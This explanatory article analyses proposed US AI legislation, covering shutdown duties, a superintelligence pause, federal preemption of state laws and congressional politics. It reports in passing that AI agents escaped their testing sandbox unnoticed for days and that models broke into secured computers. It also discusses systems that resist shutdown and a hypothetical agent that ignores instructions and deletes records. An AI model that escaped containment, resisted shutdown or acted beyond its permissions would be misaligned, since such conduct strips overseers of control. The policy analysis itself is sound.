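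The pause has no fixed end. A president who disliked the new department could leave posts empty, and the pause would continue until someone filled them. This gives companies a strong reason to want the department to succeed, but it also means the length of the pause depends partly on officials who may have no interest in safety.

The scope of the permanent ban depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists other criteria in the bill, such as the ability to speed up AI research, to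 enter secured computers without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

Some current models speed up research, and several broke into secured computers this summer. The ban could therefore apply to products already on sale if any one of these abilities were enough to trigger it. If a system had to have all of them, a dangerous model that lacked one could remain legal. The new department would have to design tests for these abilities, which was also a difficulty for earlier proposals to ban superintelligence.

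Under the House bill, individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. In their announcement, the sponsors also promised a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company. These penalties would be much harder to treat as a business expense than a daily fine.

### Objections to the bills

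Critics cited in The Standard warn that slowing American AI development could make the country less competitive. This objection applies most to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because its pause would begin before any agreement with China. The bill would tell the government to seek international agreements and use export controls, but neither is certain to hold back a rival. The Kill Switch Act would burden companies comparatively little until something went wrong. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to limit its burden by placing the heaviest duties on a few companies.

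The triggers are often vague. Under the Kill Switch Act, loss of control includes disobeying an instruction in a "high-stakes context", a term the bill doesn't define. A coding agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a bank's records might qualify, even if the cause was an ordinary mistake. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk only as one that is "present or impending". Precise definitions would give companies more certainty but might fail to cover new kinds of failure, as the testing exclusion shows. To partly compensate for the vagueness, one bill requires a proportionate response and the other requires written reasons.

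A government could also misuse a shutdown power to punish a company it disliked. That fear has some basis, since the June order applied to a company already in dispute with the Pentagon. The FRONTIER Act would give such a company more protection than it had in June, but courts could not review a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. If an unjustified order stopped all sales for 45 days, a company with Anthropic's May run rate would lose about $5.8 billion in revenue. Earlier review by a judge would reduce that danger, but it could put a dangerous model back into use before the government had assembled its evidence.

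Switching a model off can also be technically difficult. A company cannot shut down stolen or downloaded copies, yet the Kill Switch Act, unlike California's vetoed SB 1047, does not limit the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. Staff also have to know that a shutdown is needed, and OpenAI did not notice for days that its agents had left their sandbox.

Shutting down a model can also hurt customers, and TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that depend on the models. If a hospital used a model to schedule operations, a sudden shutdown could be dangerous. The Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider this risk when it writes the rules, and suggests gentler measures such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

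Supporters think these difficulties are a reason to prepare. According to Roll Call, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in a statement that no law guarantees companies can shut down a model that escapes human control. A legal duty to maintain and demonstrate that ability would at least reveal which companies lack it.

### Federal rules as a floor or a ceiling

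Under preemption, federal law displaces state law. Congress could make a federal standard a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, New York could require a report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Policy Gradients, a think-tank publication, describes the bill as overriding "new" state laws, which might suggest that existing ones would survive. But the summary from Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the clause. If Congress did not resolve the ambiguity, a court would have to.

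States would keep some powers. Their attorneys general could choose to receive federal incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal reporting rules. States could still protect children, set terms for their own use of AI and apply general laws, such as those against fraud. A state might also be able to require developers to isolate dangerous models during tests, because isolation is not disclosure, auditing or reporting. But another part of the clause preserves state rules for companies that use AI, but only if those rules impose no duties on developers over training or evaluation. Developers would probably cite that as evidence that Congress meant to keep states out of testing altogether.

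The sponsors' position on state AI rules has changed since June. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced state rules for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast. The July bill has no such time limit. Both sponsors defended uniform rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), where Trahan praised "a single, clear national standard". On 19 November, after her party's election victory, Trahan published an outline that would displace only weaker state laws and create a "federal floor". She had not published new bill text by 26 November.

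According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revised bill would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Lieu is writing another bill with a federal floor. He told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a ceiling, although he had accepted in December 2025 that a reasonable federal standard could displace state rules.

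A ceiling has practical advantages. Developers train one model for the whole country, and meeting several sets of rules costs money that could go to safety work. The promise of uniform rules may also persuade Republicans and industry to support duties they would otherwise resist. The July bill is stricter than current state laws in several respects, so replacing them would not weaken oversight at first.

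The drawback of a ceiling is that it would stop states, which have acted faster than Congress, from filling gaps revealed by later failures. The FRONTIER Act would make this worse because it lets officials raise its computation threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover it. Until it did, states could not regulate that developer in the three reserved areas. A floor would avoid this problem but give companies less reason to support the bill.

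### What investigators can compel

On 30 July a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to investigate the Hugging Face breach with independent auditors, MeriTalk reported. The coalition called the breach a "warning shot" and wanted the findings to support a rules-based process for assessing advanced AI. The researchers who studied OpenAI's agents had depended on the company for access, whereas government investigators can sometimes demand it.

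The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, has that power. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The agency can demand documents and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand. It can also act against a company that deceives consumers, which might include one that advertised safeguards it did not have.

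The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. Instead, it often obtains a settlement in which the company accepts specific duties for years, and it can seek penalties if the company breaks them. Such a settlement could make a voluntary safety promise binding without a new AI law, but only for that company and only if the agency found a violation.

In September Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported. A company is not legally required to comply with a letter from one senator, but a Senate committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, and the Senate can ask a court to enforce the subpoenas. A committee cannot fine a developer for unsafe testing or order a test to stop, though its findings can embarrass a company and provide evidence for legislation.

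An Australian parliamentary committee holding hearings on the Medicare portal incident could summon witnesses and demand documents, but a summons has little force against an executive who stays in California. A company that wants Australian government contracts may cooperate anyway. The hearings could establish when the developer first knew of the intrusion and why the government did not hear about it for 84 days.

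### The new Congress

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January, according to Lau and colleagues. They will choose the committee chairs and control most subpoenas. Some Democrats have said they will examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Casar, who complained this summer that Anthropic had not answered his questions, will be in the majority. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53 as a state senator, has won a House seat.

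AI helped shape the election. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Voters also approved more than 40 local or state measures restricting data centres. These results show that the subject matters to voters, but not that they want a particular bill. For example, someone worried about electricity prices may have no opinion on whether Homeland Security should be able to switch off a model.

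The Democrats still can't pass binding rules alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members if everyone voted and no Democrat defected. Trump could change his mind, but his June executive order ruled out compulsory licensing before new models are released, and he has since rejected a slowdown. The FRONTIER Act would not require a licence to release a model, so he may find it easier to accept than a pause.

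Democrats also disagree on how to organise the House's work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee, but some future committee chairs oppose one because they would lose influence. States may move faster than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, which makes the preemption dispute matter more in practice.

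The table gives each bill's position at the start of December.

| Bill | Committee | Sponsors' or supporters' plans |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | House Homeland Security | Lieu wants it passed before the present Congress ends |
| FRONTIER Act | House Energy and Commerce; House Science, Space, and Technology | Trahan is rewriting it, possibly without Obernolte |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | House Oversight and Government Reform; Senate Commerce | Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce it, wants a pause and a ban at the top of her party's agenda in January |

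Any bill that does not become law by 3 January will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Lieu will have more influence then, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest leadership post in November. Until January, Republicans decide which bills reach a vote in the House.

The AI measure most likely to pass before then would limit chip exports to China. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding such limits to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. These limits would restrict who can build powerful models abroad but would not require an American developer to disconnect a test machine.
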